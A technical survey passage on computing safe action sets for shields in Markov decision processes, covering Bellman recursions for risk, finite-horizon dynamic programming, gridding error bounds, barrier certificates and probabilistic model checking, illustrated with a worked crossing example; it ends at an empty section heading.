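# Computing safe action sets in Markov decision processes: model checking and dynamic programming

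## Markov decision processes, safety probabilities and shields

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decision-making in which each outcome depends partly on the decision and partly on chance. Engineers use MDPs to plan robot movements, analyse communication protocols and schedule maintenance. MDPs also underlie most of reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An agent in an uncertain environment can rarely rule out every accident, so its designers need to know how probable an accident is and how far better choices could lower that probability. A shield is a component that uses this information while the agent runs, allowing only actions whose risk is acceptable. To build a shield, one must compute, for every state of the environment and every action, the highest probability of staying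 safe after taking that action. These probabilities can be computed by dynamic programming, which comes from operations research, or by probabilistic model checking, which comes from the verification of computer systems, and the two methods overlap.

### The model and its policies

In *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, Baier, Hermanns and Katoen revisit a problem Richard Bellman studied in 1957. A machine produces perfect or defective items and sometimes breaks down. Its operator can inspect it immediately or wait until a defective item appears. The breakdowns are random, the inspections are the decisions, and the state is the number of items produced so far.

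In general, an MDP has a finite set of states. In each state s, the agent has one or more available actions, and each action a has a probability distribution over next states, where P(s,a,s') is the probability that taking a in s leads to state s'. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects the future. Most MDPs in reinforcement learning also have rewards, which are not used to calculate risk.

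An agent at a crossing, state A, has two actions, "rush" and "creep". Once it reaches the goal state or the crash state, it stays there.

| Action at A | Goal | Crash | Still at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| rush | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| creep | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) classify policies by whether they randomise and how much of the run so far they use. "Always creep" picks one action with certainty and depends only on the current state. "Creep three times, then rush" needs memory of earlier steps, and "toss a coin at every step" randomises. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens, so every event in the model has a definite probability.

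### Bad states, properties and horizons

The system's designer marks some states as bad. At the crossing, the only bad state is the crash. Model checkers accept queries written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a run unfolds. Its main operators are F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"), and ¬ means "not".

| Kind of property | Notation | Meaning at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
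| Reachability | F crash | The agent crashes sooner or later |
| Step-bounded reachability | F≤20 crash | The agent crashes within 20 steps |
| Invariance | G ¬crash | The agent never crashes |
| Reach-avoid | ¬crash U goal | The agent gets to the goal without a crash on the way |

The invariance in the third row is the simplest kind of safety property. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), one of the first papers on shields for learning agents, uses the wider definition that is standard in verification, under which a property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. In the paper's example of a hot-water tank, "the tank never overflows" is an invariance. "After the valve opens or closes, it keeps its setting for at least three seconds" is also a safety property, but no state is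 obviously bad, because whether closing the valve is wrong depends on when it opened. If the state also records how long ago the valve last moved, the violation becomes an ordinary bad state. Adding such information to the state works for safety properties generally, so most of the theory can be stated in terms of reaching bad states.

Unlike a safety requirement, the requirement that the agent eventually arrives cannot be violated by any finite run, because the agent might still arrive later. A reach-avoid property combines both kinds of requirement.

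The horizon is the number of future steps over which the designer assesses safety. It can be unlimited, as in F crash, or a fixed number h. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) suggest setting h to the length of the mission, the expected life of the battery or the duration of a safety procedure. They prefer a limit for systems that run indefinitely. If every step carries an unavoidable risk of one in a thousand, the probability of an accident is about 63 per cent within 1,000 steps and 1 over unlimited time. An unlimited horizon would therefore give every action the same probability of an accident, and the designer could not use it to compare them. An unlimited horizon suits tasks that end, such as the crossing.

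### The risk of a state and the risk of an action

Let V_min(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from state s. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define it over all policies, including those that randomise and those that remember the past. The risk of a single action follows from it:

Q_min(s,a) = Σ P(s,a,s') · V_min(s'), with the sum over all next states s'.

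Q_min(s,a) is the probability of reaching a bad state if the agent takes action a in state s and makes the safest choices from then on. V_min(s) is 1 if s is a bad state, and otherwise it equals the smallest Q_min(s,a) among the available actions. An equation like this, which relates a state's value to the values of its successors, is called a Bellman equation.

V_min is the smallest solution of that equation, and the method in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) relies on this fact. The equation alone does not determine the value at the goal. The agent stays there forever, so the equation for that state is V_min(goal) = V_min(goal), which any probability satisfies. The correct value is the smallest one, 0.

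Maximising the probability of safety is equivalent to minimising risk. Under any one policy, a run either reaches a bad state or never does, so the probability of G ¬bad is 1 minus the probability of F bad. A policy that minimises the probability of F bad therefore maximises the probability of G ¬bad, and the maximal safety probability from s is 1 − V_min(s). Papers use both forms, and subtracting from 1 converts either to the other. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses the maximal probability of a safe run of h steps, whereas *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the minimal probability of a violation within h steps, which it calls the risk.

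Reach-avoid properties are harder to convert. If the agent at the crossing had a third action, "stand still forever", its lowest risk would be 0, but it would never arrive if it used that action. With only "rush" and "creep", each step ends the crossing with probability at least 0.11, so the agent eventually reaches the goal or crashes under every policy, and the best probability of a safe arrival is exactly 1 − V_min(A).

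What is V_min(A)? Rushing crashes with probability 0.1. For the policy that always creeps, call the risk x. The first step crashes with probability 0.01, and with probability 0.89 the agent is back where it started and faces the same risk x again. Hence

x = 0.01 + 0.89x, so 0.11x = 0.01 and x = 0.01/0.11 = 1/11, or about 0.091.

Always creeping is safer than rushing or any mixture of the two. A policy that creeps k times and then rushes has risk 1/11 + 0.89^k/110, which is above 1/11 for every k, and a randomised policy's risk is an average over such cases. So V_min(A) and Q_min(A, creep) are both 1/11, and Q_min(A, rush) is 0.1.

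The gap is only about 0.009 because the creeping agent takes its small risk about nine times on average before it finishes crossing. Over a single step, the difference looks much larger, since one creep has a 0.01 probability of ending in a crash and one rush has a 0.1 probability. An agent rewarded for speed has good grounds to rush, because rushing saves about eight steps for less than one percentage point of extra risk, and shields are designed to handle such conflicts between reward and risk.

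### What a shield does

Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the choice the agent's policy has just made, and returns the choice that the environment receives. The definition does not depend on how the agent made its choice, so the same shield works for a neural network, a hand-written controller or an agent that acts at random.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the agent a set of allowed actions to choose from, the safe action set. A post-shield, or post-posed shield, passes on the agent's chosen action if it is acceptable and otherwise replaces it. Suppose the designer of the crossing uses one of several possible threshold rules and tolerates a risk of up to 0.095. The pre-shield then offers the set {creep}, and the post-shield replaces "rush" with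 "creep".

Pre-shields and post-shields carry the same information. Heck and colleagues obtain a pre-shield from a post-shield by collecting the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. To obtain a post-shield from a pre-shield, they keep any choice that the pre-shield allows and project any other onto the actions with the lowest risk. Under this projection, an agent that intended to rush with probability 0.7 and creep with probability 0.3 would creep with probability 1. For absolute safety, *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) likewise builds its post-posed shield by taking one of the actions that the preemptive shield returns, with no further information about the environment.

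In practice, the choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield depends on the learning algorithm. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield easy to add. A post-shield works with almost any algorithm, but if the agent chooses "rush" and the shield executes "creep", it is unclear which action should get the reward. For the blocked action, Alshiekh and colleagues consider either a negative reward or the reward that the replacement earned. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the executed action, because otherwise actions are no longer linked to their consequences.

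All the heavy computation happens in advance. Rieder and colleagues describe a typical shield at run time as a large lookup table that maps states to allowed actions.

### Shielding in training and in operation

A reinforcement learner has to try actions to find out what they do. Many algorithms therefore choose a random action in a small fraction of steps, and at the crossing an untrained agent is as likely to rush as to creep. A penalty for crashing helps only after the agent has crashed, perhaps many times. If the agent trains in the physical world, those crashes are real, and a shield that is active from the first episode makes them less likely.

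Alshiekh and colleagues explain why a post-posed shield must stay in place after training, however the agent handles rewards for blocked actions. If the agent penalizes blocked actions, it will tend to avoid them, but its final policy may still include some. If it gives them the reward of the replacement action, it has no reason to avoid them, because in its experience "rush" always turned out as well as "creep". Without the shield, such an agent may crash at the first crossing, even if it was perfectly safe during training.

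Könighofer and colleagues tested how shielding affects training with a simulated drone that has to deliver a package on a grid with buildings. In each cell, the wind pushes the drone off course with probability 0.05. They trained it without a shield and with each of three shields, which limited the risk over the next 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The unshielded drone learned the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings, while the zero-risk shield forced a long detour around them. Stricter shields led to fewer collisions during training. The drones with the 0.03 and 0.05 shields learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one with the zero-risk shield. One grid world is weak evidence that shielding helps learning in general, and Könighofer and colleagues warn that a restrictive shield can hold learning back because it hinders exploration.

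### What the designer must already know

Every number so far came from the transition probabilities in the table, which the agent did not have to discover. The central assumption of the field is that the designer of a shield knows the part of the model that matters for safety. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall state this assumption as a condition of their guarantee, and Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that the validity of the results depends only on the quality of the model.

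The assumption doesn't require the designer to know the whole environment, only the parts that affect safety. In Jansen and colleagues' example of an autonomous taxi, where the passengers wait affects what the taxi earns but not whether it collides, so the safety-relevant model can leave it out. The agent can learn about rewards by trial and error while the shield guards against collisions. For absolute safety, Alshiekh and colleagues need only a coarse abstraction, without probabilities, that covers everything the real environment might do.

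Probabilistic safety depends on the values of the transition probabilities, and small errors in them can change which action is safer. Suppose the true probability of a crash in one creep is 0.012 instead of 0.01, while the chance of reaching the goal stays at 0.10. The risk of always creeping is then 0.012/0.112, about 0.107, which makes rushing the safer action, as it is whenever the true crash probability exceeds 1/90, about 0.0111. A shield that offers {creep} based on the original table would then force the agent to take the riskier action. Könighofer and colleagues give a less numerical example, noting that a shield can keep a vehicle out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that the vision system has classified an object correctly.

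Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) say in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that designers rarely have such knowledge in practice. They estimate the probabilities from data instead, as do Brorholt and colleagues.

### In what sense the two approaches differ

Dynamic programming is one of the methods that model checkers use to compute V_min. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list three standard ways for a model checker to compute the probability of reaching a set of states. Linear programming turns the Bellman equation into a system of inequalities and solves them together. Policy iteration starts from some policy and improves it until no improvement remains. Value iteration, which is a form of dynamic programming, starts from a rough guess and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. Most tools use value iteration because it handles large models best. Könighofer and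 colleagues describe computing a probabilistic shield as solving a dynamic program, and Rieder and colleagues use model-checking tools such as PRISM and Storm for the same computation.

Dynamic programming and probabilistic model checking differ in how much of the work they cover. When dynamic programming is used on its own, someone writes a Bellman recursion for the problem at hand and decides what the states are, which of them are bad and when to stop iterating. The program then does the arithmetic. Probabilistic model checking covers the whole procedure from a formal property to a number. The user supplies a description of the model and a query, which for the crossing would be P_min=? [F crash], and the tool does the rest, including an analysis of the model's graph before any arithmetic begins. Baier and colleagues stress that the user needs no expertise in these techniques, and that the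 tool also returns an optimal policy as a by-product.

The difference hardly matters for the crossing, where the recursion is one line long and both methods give 1/11. It matters more for the water tank, because the rule about the valve refers to the past. A programmer who writes the recursion by hand must notice that the state needs a timer, add it and update it correctly, whereas a model checker constructs the equivalent memory from the formula.

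## Dynamic programming over a fixed number of steps

Risk is easiest to compute when the designer fixes the number of steps in advance. An agent in a safe state can reach a bad state within h steps only by making one move and then reaching a bad state within the remaining h − 1 steps. A program can therefore compute the risks for h steps from those for h − 1 steps, starting from zero steps, where the risk is 1 in bad states and 0 in safe ones.

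### The recursion for risk

Let V_k(s) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching a bad state from s within k steps. The initial values are V_0(s) = 1 if s is bad and V_0(s) = 0 otherwise. For k = 1, 2, ..., h, the program then computes

Q_k(s,a) = Σ P(s,a,s') · V_{k−1}(s'), with the sum over all next states s',

V_k(s) = 1 if s is bad, and otherwise the smallest Q_k(s,a) among the available actions.

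Q_k(s,a) is the risk of taking action a in state s when k steps remain. Control engineers call the calculation of Q_k a backward recursion because it starts at the end of the mission and moves towards the beginning.

At the crossing, V_0(A) is 0. With one step remaining, creeping has a risk of 0.01 and rushing has a risk of 0.1, so V_1(A) is 0.01. With two steps remaining, creeping crashes immediately with probability 0.01 and leaves the agent at A with probability 0.89, so its risk is 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.01 = 0.0189. Rushing ends the crossing in one step, so its risk stays at 0.1. Creeping is safer at every horizon, with a risk of (1 − 0.89^k)/11 when k steps remain.

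| Steps remaining | Risk of creeping | Risk of rushing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.0189 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.0339 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.0457 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.0507 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0626 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.0821 | 0.1 |
| no limit | 0.0909 | 0.1 |

Suppose the designer allows an action if its risk is at most 0.05. Creeping is then allowed for horizons of up to six steps, but not for longer ones. Rushing is not allowed for any horizon, so with a horizon of seven or more steps the agent has no allowed action, and the shield needs another rule for such states. A longer horizon never lowers an action's risk, so under a fixed threshold it can remove actions from the allowed set but not add any.

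### Why the allowed set depends on the steps remaining

A designer can apply these numbers to a mission of fixed length or to a moving horizon. At the start of a ten-step mission, creeping has a risk of 0.063, which exceeds the limit of 0.05. If the agent is still at A with six steps left, creeping has a risk of 0.046, which is within the limit. The risk of an action in a given state depends on the number of steps left, so the shield needs a separate table of risks for each number. A shield with a moving horizon always limits the risk over the next h steps, so it needs only the last table, Q_h. The drone shields of Könighofer and colleagues used a moving horizon of 20 steps.

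The time remaining can also change which action is safest. In the altered crossing from the previous section, where one creep crashes with probability 0.012 instead of 0.01, rushing is safer when there is no step limit. With 22 steps remaining, creeping has a risk of 0.0993, slightly below the 0.1 of rushing, but with 23 steps remaining its risk is 0.1002. The safest policy is to rush if at least 23 steps remain and to creep otherwise. Crashes after the deadline do not count, so an agent close to the deadline can lower its measured risk by delaying.

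This dependence on time disappears when the number of steps is unlimited. *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) proves that one fixed rule from states to actions then achieves the highest possible probability of reaching a target before leaving a safe region. The proof assumes that the model meets some continuity conditions and that every run eventually reaches the target or leaves the region.

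### Arriving safely before the deadline

For a reach-avoid property, the program computes the highest probability R_k(s) of reaching the target within k steps without entering a bad state on the way. The initial values are R_0(s) = 1 if s is in the target and 0 otherwise. For k ≥ 1,

R_k(s) is 1 if s is in the target, 0 if s is bad, and otherwise the maximum over actions a of Σ_{s'} P(s,a,s') · R_{k−1}(s').

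With one step left at the crossing, rushing succeeds with probability 0.9 and creeping with probability 0.1. With two steps left, creeping and then rushing succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.89 × 0.9 = 0.901, which is slightly better than rushing at once. However many steps there are, the best plan is to creep until one step remains and then rush.

Under this plan, the agent reaches the goal safely within ten steps with probability 0.906 and crashes with probability 0.094. An agent that creeps at every step crashes with probability 0.063 but reaches the goal with probability only 0.626, because in 31 per cent of runs it is still at A after the tenth step. Requiring only low risk over a fixed horizon therefore rewards delay, and the two recursions can select different actions in the same state.

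### What the recursion costs

In each round, the program multiplies each transition probability by one stored value and adds up the products. The total work is proportional to h times the number of transitions, where a transition is a state, an action and a next state with positive probability. A model with a million states, four actions per state and three possible outcomes per action has 12 million transitions. A horizon of 100 steps requires 1.2 billion multiplications, which an ordinary laptop performs in seconds. The program needs to keep only the previous round's values, unless the shield will count down the remaining steps, in which case it must keep the table from every round.

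Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input, and by that measure the recursion is slow. The number 1,000,000 takes only 20 binary digits to write, but the recursion needs a million rounds, and each extra digit doubles the number of rounds. For a single fixed policy, the program can take a shortcut by repeatedly squaring the matrix of transition probabilities and multiplying some of the results together, which covers a million steps with about 20 squarings. The shortcut fails when the program has to choose the best action in every round, because the best action can change from one round to the next, as it did at the altered crossing.

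Deciding whether a given action is an optimal first move in an MDP is EXPTIME-complete when the horizon h is written in binary, so every algorithm for this problem takes exponential time on some inputs. This matters little for shields with horizons of tens or hundreds of steps. For very long horizons, the values usually settle long before the last round, and a designer would compute the risk without a step limit instead.

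### What a short horizon misses

A short horizon takes little computation, but it misses any danger that takes longer to arrive. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop, and it covers 48 of those metres in the first two seconds. If the car is 60 metres from a wall and a shield computes risk over only the next two seconds, the computed risk is zero, because the car can brake and not reach the wall in that time, even though a collision is already certain. The horizon has to cover the longest delay between an irreversible decision and its consequence, which for this car, at ten decisions per second, means at least 50 steps.

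Small risks can also add up beyond a moving horizon. At the crossing with the original probabilities, a shield with a six-step horizon and a limit of 0.05 allows creeping every time, because each new calculation gives a risk of 0.046. The agent creeps until it arrives or crashes, and its total risk is 0.091, almost twice the limit.

Different initial values can fix the first fault. Larger initial values never produce smaller results in the recursion, so if the designer sets V_0(s) to an upper bound on the unlimited-horizon risk of s, instead of to 0, every later V_k(s) is also an upper bound on that risk. For the car, setting V_0 to 1 wherever the stopping distance exceeds the distance to the wall is enough. A two-second recursion then gives the right answer at 60 metres. The method requires knowing such a bound, and a loose one, such as 1 everywhere, can make every action look dangerous.

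### Continuous states

The positions and speeds of vehicles vary continuously, so a program cannot list every possible state. Control engineers study the safety problem for such systems under the name stochastic reachability. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) formulates it for systems whose state has a discrete part, called the mode, and a continuous part.

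Their running example is a house with one heater that can warm one room at a time. The mode records which room the heater is warming, if any, and the continuous part is the room temperatures. In each step, a room's temperature changes through heat exchange with its neighbours and the outside air, heat from the heater if it is on there, and a random disturbance. The controller chooses a room to heat, but a switching command can have some probability of failing or taking effect late. The aim is to keep all the temperatures within a given range.

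Write D for the safe set, and let 1_D(s) be 1 if s lies in D and 0 otherwise. For a run through states s_0, s_1, ..., s_N, the product

1_D(s_0) · 1_D(s_1) · ... · 1_D(s_N)

is 1 if the run stays in D throughout, and a single unsafe state makes it 0. The expected value of the product is therefore the probability of staying safe. Ordinary dynamic programming adds up costs or rewards over time, whereas here the terms multiply, but Abate and colleagues proved that a backward recursion still finds the maximum over policies that depend on the current state and time. If S_k(s) is the highest probability of remaining in D from time k to time N, then

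S_N(s) = 1_D(s), and S_k(s) = 1_D(s) · sup over a of ∫ S_{k+1}(s') P(ds' | s,a).

The integral replaces the sum over next states, and N − k steps remain at time k. The supremum replaces the maximum because an infinite set of actions may contain better and better choices without a best one. With finitely many actions, a safest policy always exists.

Abate and colleagues also wrote the risk as the expected value of a maximum, which is 1 if the run is ever outside D and 0 otherwise. They derived a second recursion for this form and proved that it gives 1 − S_k(s) at every step. They call the set of states with S_0(s) ≥ 1 − ε the maximal probabilistic safe set. With ε = 0.05, state A at the crossing belongs to this set for horizons of up to six steps. Their method also lets D change over time, so a designer can require a house to warm up first and then stay within a narrow temperature range.

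Summers and Lygeros, in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2010), extended the theory to reach-avoid problems. The target set G lies inside D, and a run succeeds if it is in G at some time j and was in D but outside G at all earlier times. At most one j can satisfy this, so the success probability is the expected value of a sum of products, one for each j. The recursion starts with R_N(s) = 1 in G and 0 elsewhere. At earlier times, R_k(s) is 1 in G, 0 outside D, and otherwise the highest expected value of R_{k+1} that any action achieves.

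Lesser and Oishi (2014) explain in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* that one can also handle the product by adding a single bit to the state. The bit records whether the run has stayed safe so far, so only the final state matters, and the problem becomes an ordinary one with additive costs. Model checkers handle more complicated properties by using an automaton in place of the bit. Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2014) proved in *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes* that, for continuous-state models, a wide class of properties described by automata reduces to reaching a set once or reaching it infinitely often.

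All these recursions assume that the controller knows the current state exactly. Lesser and Oishi warn that if the real controller has only noisy measurements, the computed probability may be too optimistic. For that case, they derive a recursion that replaces the state with a summary of all past measurements and actions. This recursion is harder to compute because the summary is a function over the whole state space.

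### Gridding and its error

The integral recursion usually can't be solved by hand. The usual approximation, gridding, divides the safe set into small cells and picks one representative point in each. For every representative and action, the program computes the probability of landing in each cell. It then runs the ordinary recursion on a finite MDP whose states are the cells, treating everything outside the safe set as bad. Every other point in a cell receives the value of that cell's representative. Abate, Katoen and colleagues use such an approximation to turn a continuous system into a finite Markov chain, which they then check with a model checker.

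Abate, Amin and colleagues (2007), in *Computational Approaches to Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, proved a bound on the error. They assume that the transition probabilities change gradually with the state. More exactly, the probabilities of mode changes and the densities of the next continuous state must be Lipschitz, which means that a move of distance d changes them by at most a constant times d. It follows that the safety probability is also Lipschitz inside the safe set, with the constant

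L = m·k_1 + λ·(k_2 + (m − 1)·k_3).

Here m is the number of modes and λ is the largest volume of the safe set in any mode. The Lipschitz constants are k_1 for the mode probabilities, k_2 for the density when the mode stays the same, and k_3 for the density when the mode changes.

If Δ is the largest diameter of a cell, replacing the values in a cell with a single value adds an error of at most L·Δ per step. Averaging over next states does not enlarge earlier errors, so the total error after N steps is at most N·L·Δ.

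The policy computed on the grid is also slightly worse than the true optimal policy. Abate, Amin and colleagues bound this loss with a second recursion and say it grows linearly with the horizon N, but the recursion they print sums to N(N + 1)·L·Δ, which grows quadratically.

These bounds can require very fine grids. Consider a point on a line that moves in every step by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and that should stay between −1 and 1 for 20 steps. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) uses this random walk to test another method. There is one mode, λ is 2, and the steepest slope of the normal density is about 0.242/0.1², or 24.2, so L is about 48. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the cells must be about 0.00001 wide, so a single variable needs roughly 194,000 cells. A standard deviation of 0.01 would require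 a hundred times as many, since the slope of the density grows with the inverse square of the standard deviation. The bound adds up the worst case in every step, so the actual error on a much coarser grid may be far smaller than the bound, but this is not guaranteed.

A shield can still use a grid safely if it adds the error bound to the computed risk before comparing it with the limit. Suppose the computed risk of an action is 0.045, the error bound is 0.01 and the limit is 0.05. The true risk may be as high as 0.055, so the shield has to block the action. With a coarse grid, the shield therefore blocks some actions that may be safe, but without a valid error bound it may allow dangerous ones.

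### How the grid grows with the number of dimensions

Each continuous variable adds a dimension to the grid. With 100 cells per axis and 8 bytes per value, a single table of risks has the following size.

| Continuous variables | Cells | Memory for one table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | 80 kB |
| 3 | 10^6 | 8 MB |
| 4 | 10^8 | 0.8 GB |
| 6 | 10^12 | 8 TB |

A model of a car on a flat surface has four variables if it includes the car's two coordinates, heading and speed. Adding a second car raises the number of variables to eight and the size of the table to 80 million gigabytes. This exponential growth, which Bellman named the curse of dimensionality, is the main obstacle to dynamic programming on continuous systems.

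The error bound makes the growth worse for long horizons. If the horizon doubles, the designer has to halve the cell size to keep N·L·Δ constant, and this multiplies the number of cells by 16 in four dimensions. The transition probabilities also take up memory, often more than the values. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, note that storing the full transition matrix is practical only for systems with few dimensions.

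In the heating problem of Abate, Amin and colleagues, a house with n rooms and one heater has n + 1 modes and up to n(n + 1) + 1 commands. With 100 temperature levels per room, a four-room house has 500 million combinations of mode and temperatures, and up to 21 commands. But the random disturbances of the rooms are independent, and a room's next temperature depends only on that room, its neighbours, the outside air and the heater. Abate, Amin and colleagues suggest using this kind of structure to store the model more compactly, which would partly ease the growth.

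### Linear programming and approximate dynamic programming

Approximate dynamic programming avoids storing a value for every cell by using a formula with a few adjustable numbers to approximate the safety probability everywhere. The formula may be a neural network or a weighted sum of simple functions, and the program adjusts the numbers until the formula nearly satisfies the recursion.

Schmid and Lygeros set the problem up as a linear program. They look for functions S_0, ..., S_{N−1} on the safe set, with S_N = 1, that satisfy

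S_k(s) ≥ ∫ S_{k+1}(s') P(ds' | s,a) for every safe state s and every action a,

where the integral runs over the safe set. Working backwards from the last step, one can show that any functions that satisfy these inequalities are at least as large as the true maximal safety probabilities. The smallest such functions are the true ones, so the program minimises a weighted average of the S_k. There are infinitely many states, and hence infinitely many unknowns and inequalities. In practice, Schmid and Lygeros restrict the search to weighted sums of bell-shaped functions, called radial basis functions, and impose the inequalities only at randomly sampled states and actions.

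If the inequalities hold everywhere, the approximation gives an upper bound on the best safety probability, and so a lower bound on risk. With sampling, the inequalities may fail between the samples, so even this bound has only a probabilistic guarantee. To certify an action as safe enough, the designer of a shield needs an upper bound on risk instead, for example from a separate analysis of the resulting policy.

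Schmid and Lygeros compared this method with gridding on a simulated robot in a room of 50 by 50 metres with interior walls. In each step, the robot chooses a direction and moves three metres, with a random error in its heading, and it must reach a corner without hitting a wall. For the grid, they estimated the transition probabilities from 1,000 simulated moves per cell and action. They ran both methods at several resolutions and report these times for 20 steps on a tablet computer:

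| Method | Unknowns per step | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, 25 × 25 cells | 625 | 4 s |
| Grid, 100 × 100 cells | 10,000 | 90 s |
| 5 × 5 basis functions | 25 | 27 s |
| 20 × 20 basis functions | 400 | 5,355 s |

The 400 basis functions took about 60 times as long as the 10,000 cells. Schmid and Lygeros attribute most of the difference to their implementation, which computed the grid's transition probabilities once but drew new samples for the basis functions in every step. The basis functions also generally gave higher success probabilities than the grid, which is consistent with the direction of error in the inequalities. In two dimensions, the grid was faster and less sensitive to its resolution. Basis functions can be worthwhile only if a small number of them is enough in higher dimensions, and Schmid and Lygeros say that the computation needed for both approximations grows exponentially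 with the number of state and action variables.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function, or barrier certificate, gives an upper bound on risk without solving the recursion. The designer looks for a function v that is at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 in every bad state, and whose expected value rises by at most β in one step from any safe state. The risk over T steps from state s is then at most

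v(s) + T·β.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. With no steps remaining, the risk is at most v(s), because v is at least 1 in the bad states. Suppose the bound v + kβ holds for k steps. From a safe state, the risk over k + 1 steps is the average of the k-step risks at the next states. This is at most the average of v at those states plus kβ, and so at most v(s) + (k + 1)β. The bound also holds in a bad state, since v is at least 1 there.

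For the agent that always creeps at the crossing, one choice of v is 1 at the crash and 0 elsewhere. The expected value of v then rises by 0.01 at A, so β = 0.01 and the bound grows by 0.01 per step. Over six steps the bound is 0.06, but the true risk is 0.046, so a shield that uses this bound with a limit of 0.05 would block creeping even though it is safe enough. Setting v(A) to 1/11 makes the expected value at A equal to v(A), so β can be 0 and the bound is 0.091 for any number of steps. A barrier that works well for a long horizon can therefore give a loose bound for a short one.

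Chen and colleagues work with a more general condition that has a second parameter, α > 0. In every safe state, the expected next value of v may be at most v(s)/α + β, and the bound on risk becomes

v(s)·α^(−T) + β·(1 + α^(−1) + ... + α^(−(T−1))).

When α = 1, this is the simple bound. When α is greater than 1, the factor α^(−T) shrinks the first term, but the true risk in a bad state is always 1, so the bound must not fall below 1 there. Earlier methods ensured this by restricting α and β in advance. Chen and colleagues compared the bound with the dynamic programming recursion step by step and found that the restriction was stronger than necessary. In each bad state, the bound either only rises or only falls as the horizon grows, so checking it at both ends of the horizon is enough.

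They search for v among polynomials. They require certain expressions to be sums of squares of polynomials, which ensures that the expressions are non-negative everywhere. A numerical solver chooses the coefficients. The dynamics must be polynomial, and the designer must describe the safe set by polynomial inequalities. The method is appealing because a polynomial of degree 4 in six variables has only 210 coefficients, whereas a grid with 100 cells per axis has 10^12 cells.

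The bounds can be loose, as the published tests show. In one system, each step multiplies the single variable x by a random number between −1.5 and 0.5. x starts at −0.9 and should stay between −1 and 1 for 50 steps. An exhaustive computation gives a 0.2321 risk of leaving this range, while the best bound is 0.5891 from the new conditions and 0.5903 from the older ones. The improvement is clearer when α is badly chosen. At α = 1.01, the new bound is 0.5915 and an older one is 0.7428. On the random walk between −1 and 1, where the point starts within 0.1 of the centre, the new and old conditions give the same best bound, 0.19, although a standard inequality for symmetric random walks shows that the true risk is below 0.06.

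Chen and colleagues also derived barriers for reach-avoid properties, which need a lower bound on the probability of success. For the first system, with the target between −0.6 and 0.6, the exact probability is 0.7708. Their lower bound rises from 0.2027 with polynomials of degree 2 to 0.6080 with degree 14. All these bounds are conservative, apart from possible rounding errors in the solver. But Chen and colleagues tested only one-dimensional systems and reported no running times, so their results do not establish that the method works well in high dimensions, where it seems most attractive.

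The systems in these tests have no actions to choose, and Chen and colleagues leave controller design to future work. A shield could still use a barrier for a fixed backup policy, such as always creeping. If the agent takes action a now and follows the backup policy afterwards, its risk over T steps is at most the expected next value of v plus (T − 1)·β. The shield can compute this bound separately for each action. If the backup policy is far from the safest one, the shield will block actions that a better policy would make acceptable.

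### Grid-based shields

Brorholt and co-authors have built shields for hybrid systems on a grid without computing probabilities. They record which cells the system can reach from each cell under each action. The result is a finite game in which the environment may choose any possible outcome, however improbable. The shield allows an action only if, from every cell the action can lead to, the agent can avoid the bad cells forever, whatever the environment does.

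Computing exactly which cells are reachable is hard when the motion is nonlinear or changes abruptly, as when a ball bounces. Brorholt and his co-authors therefore simulate the system from several points in each cell and record where it ends up. The simulations can miss a reachable cell, so the shield's safety is supported by statistical evidence but not proved. A method that covers every possible outcome from a cell would give a proof, but it may add outcomes that never occur and block actions unnecessarily.

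Since the game ignores probabilities, it suits systems in which the agent can avoid accidents entirely. At the crossing, creeping and rushing can both lead to a crash, so this kind of shield would allow neither.

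## How a probabilistic model checker processes a safety property

A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm first builds the states of the MDP from the user's description. If the property refers to earlier steps, the tool also converts the property's formula into an automaton and combines it with the model. It then searches the resulting graph for states whose risk is exactly 0 or 1, and uses the dynamic programming from the previous section only to compute the risk of the remaining states.

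### From a model file to a graph

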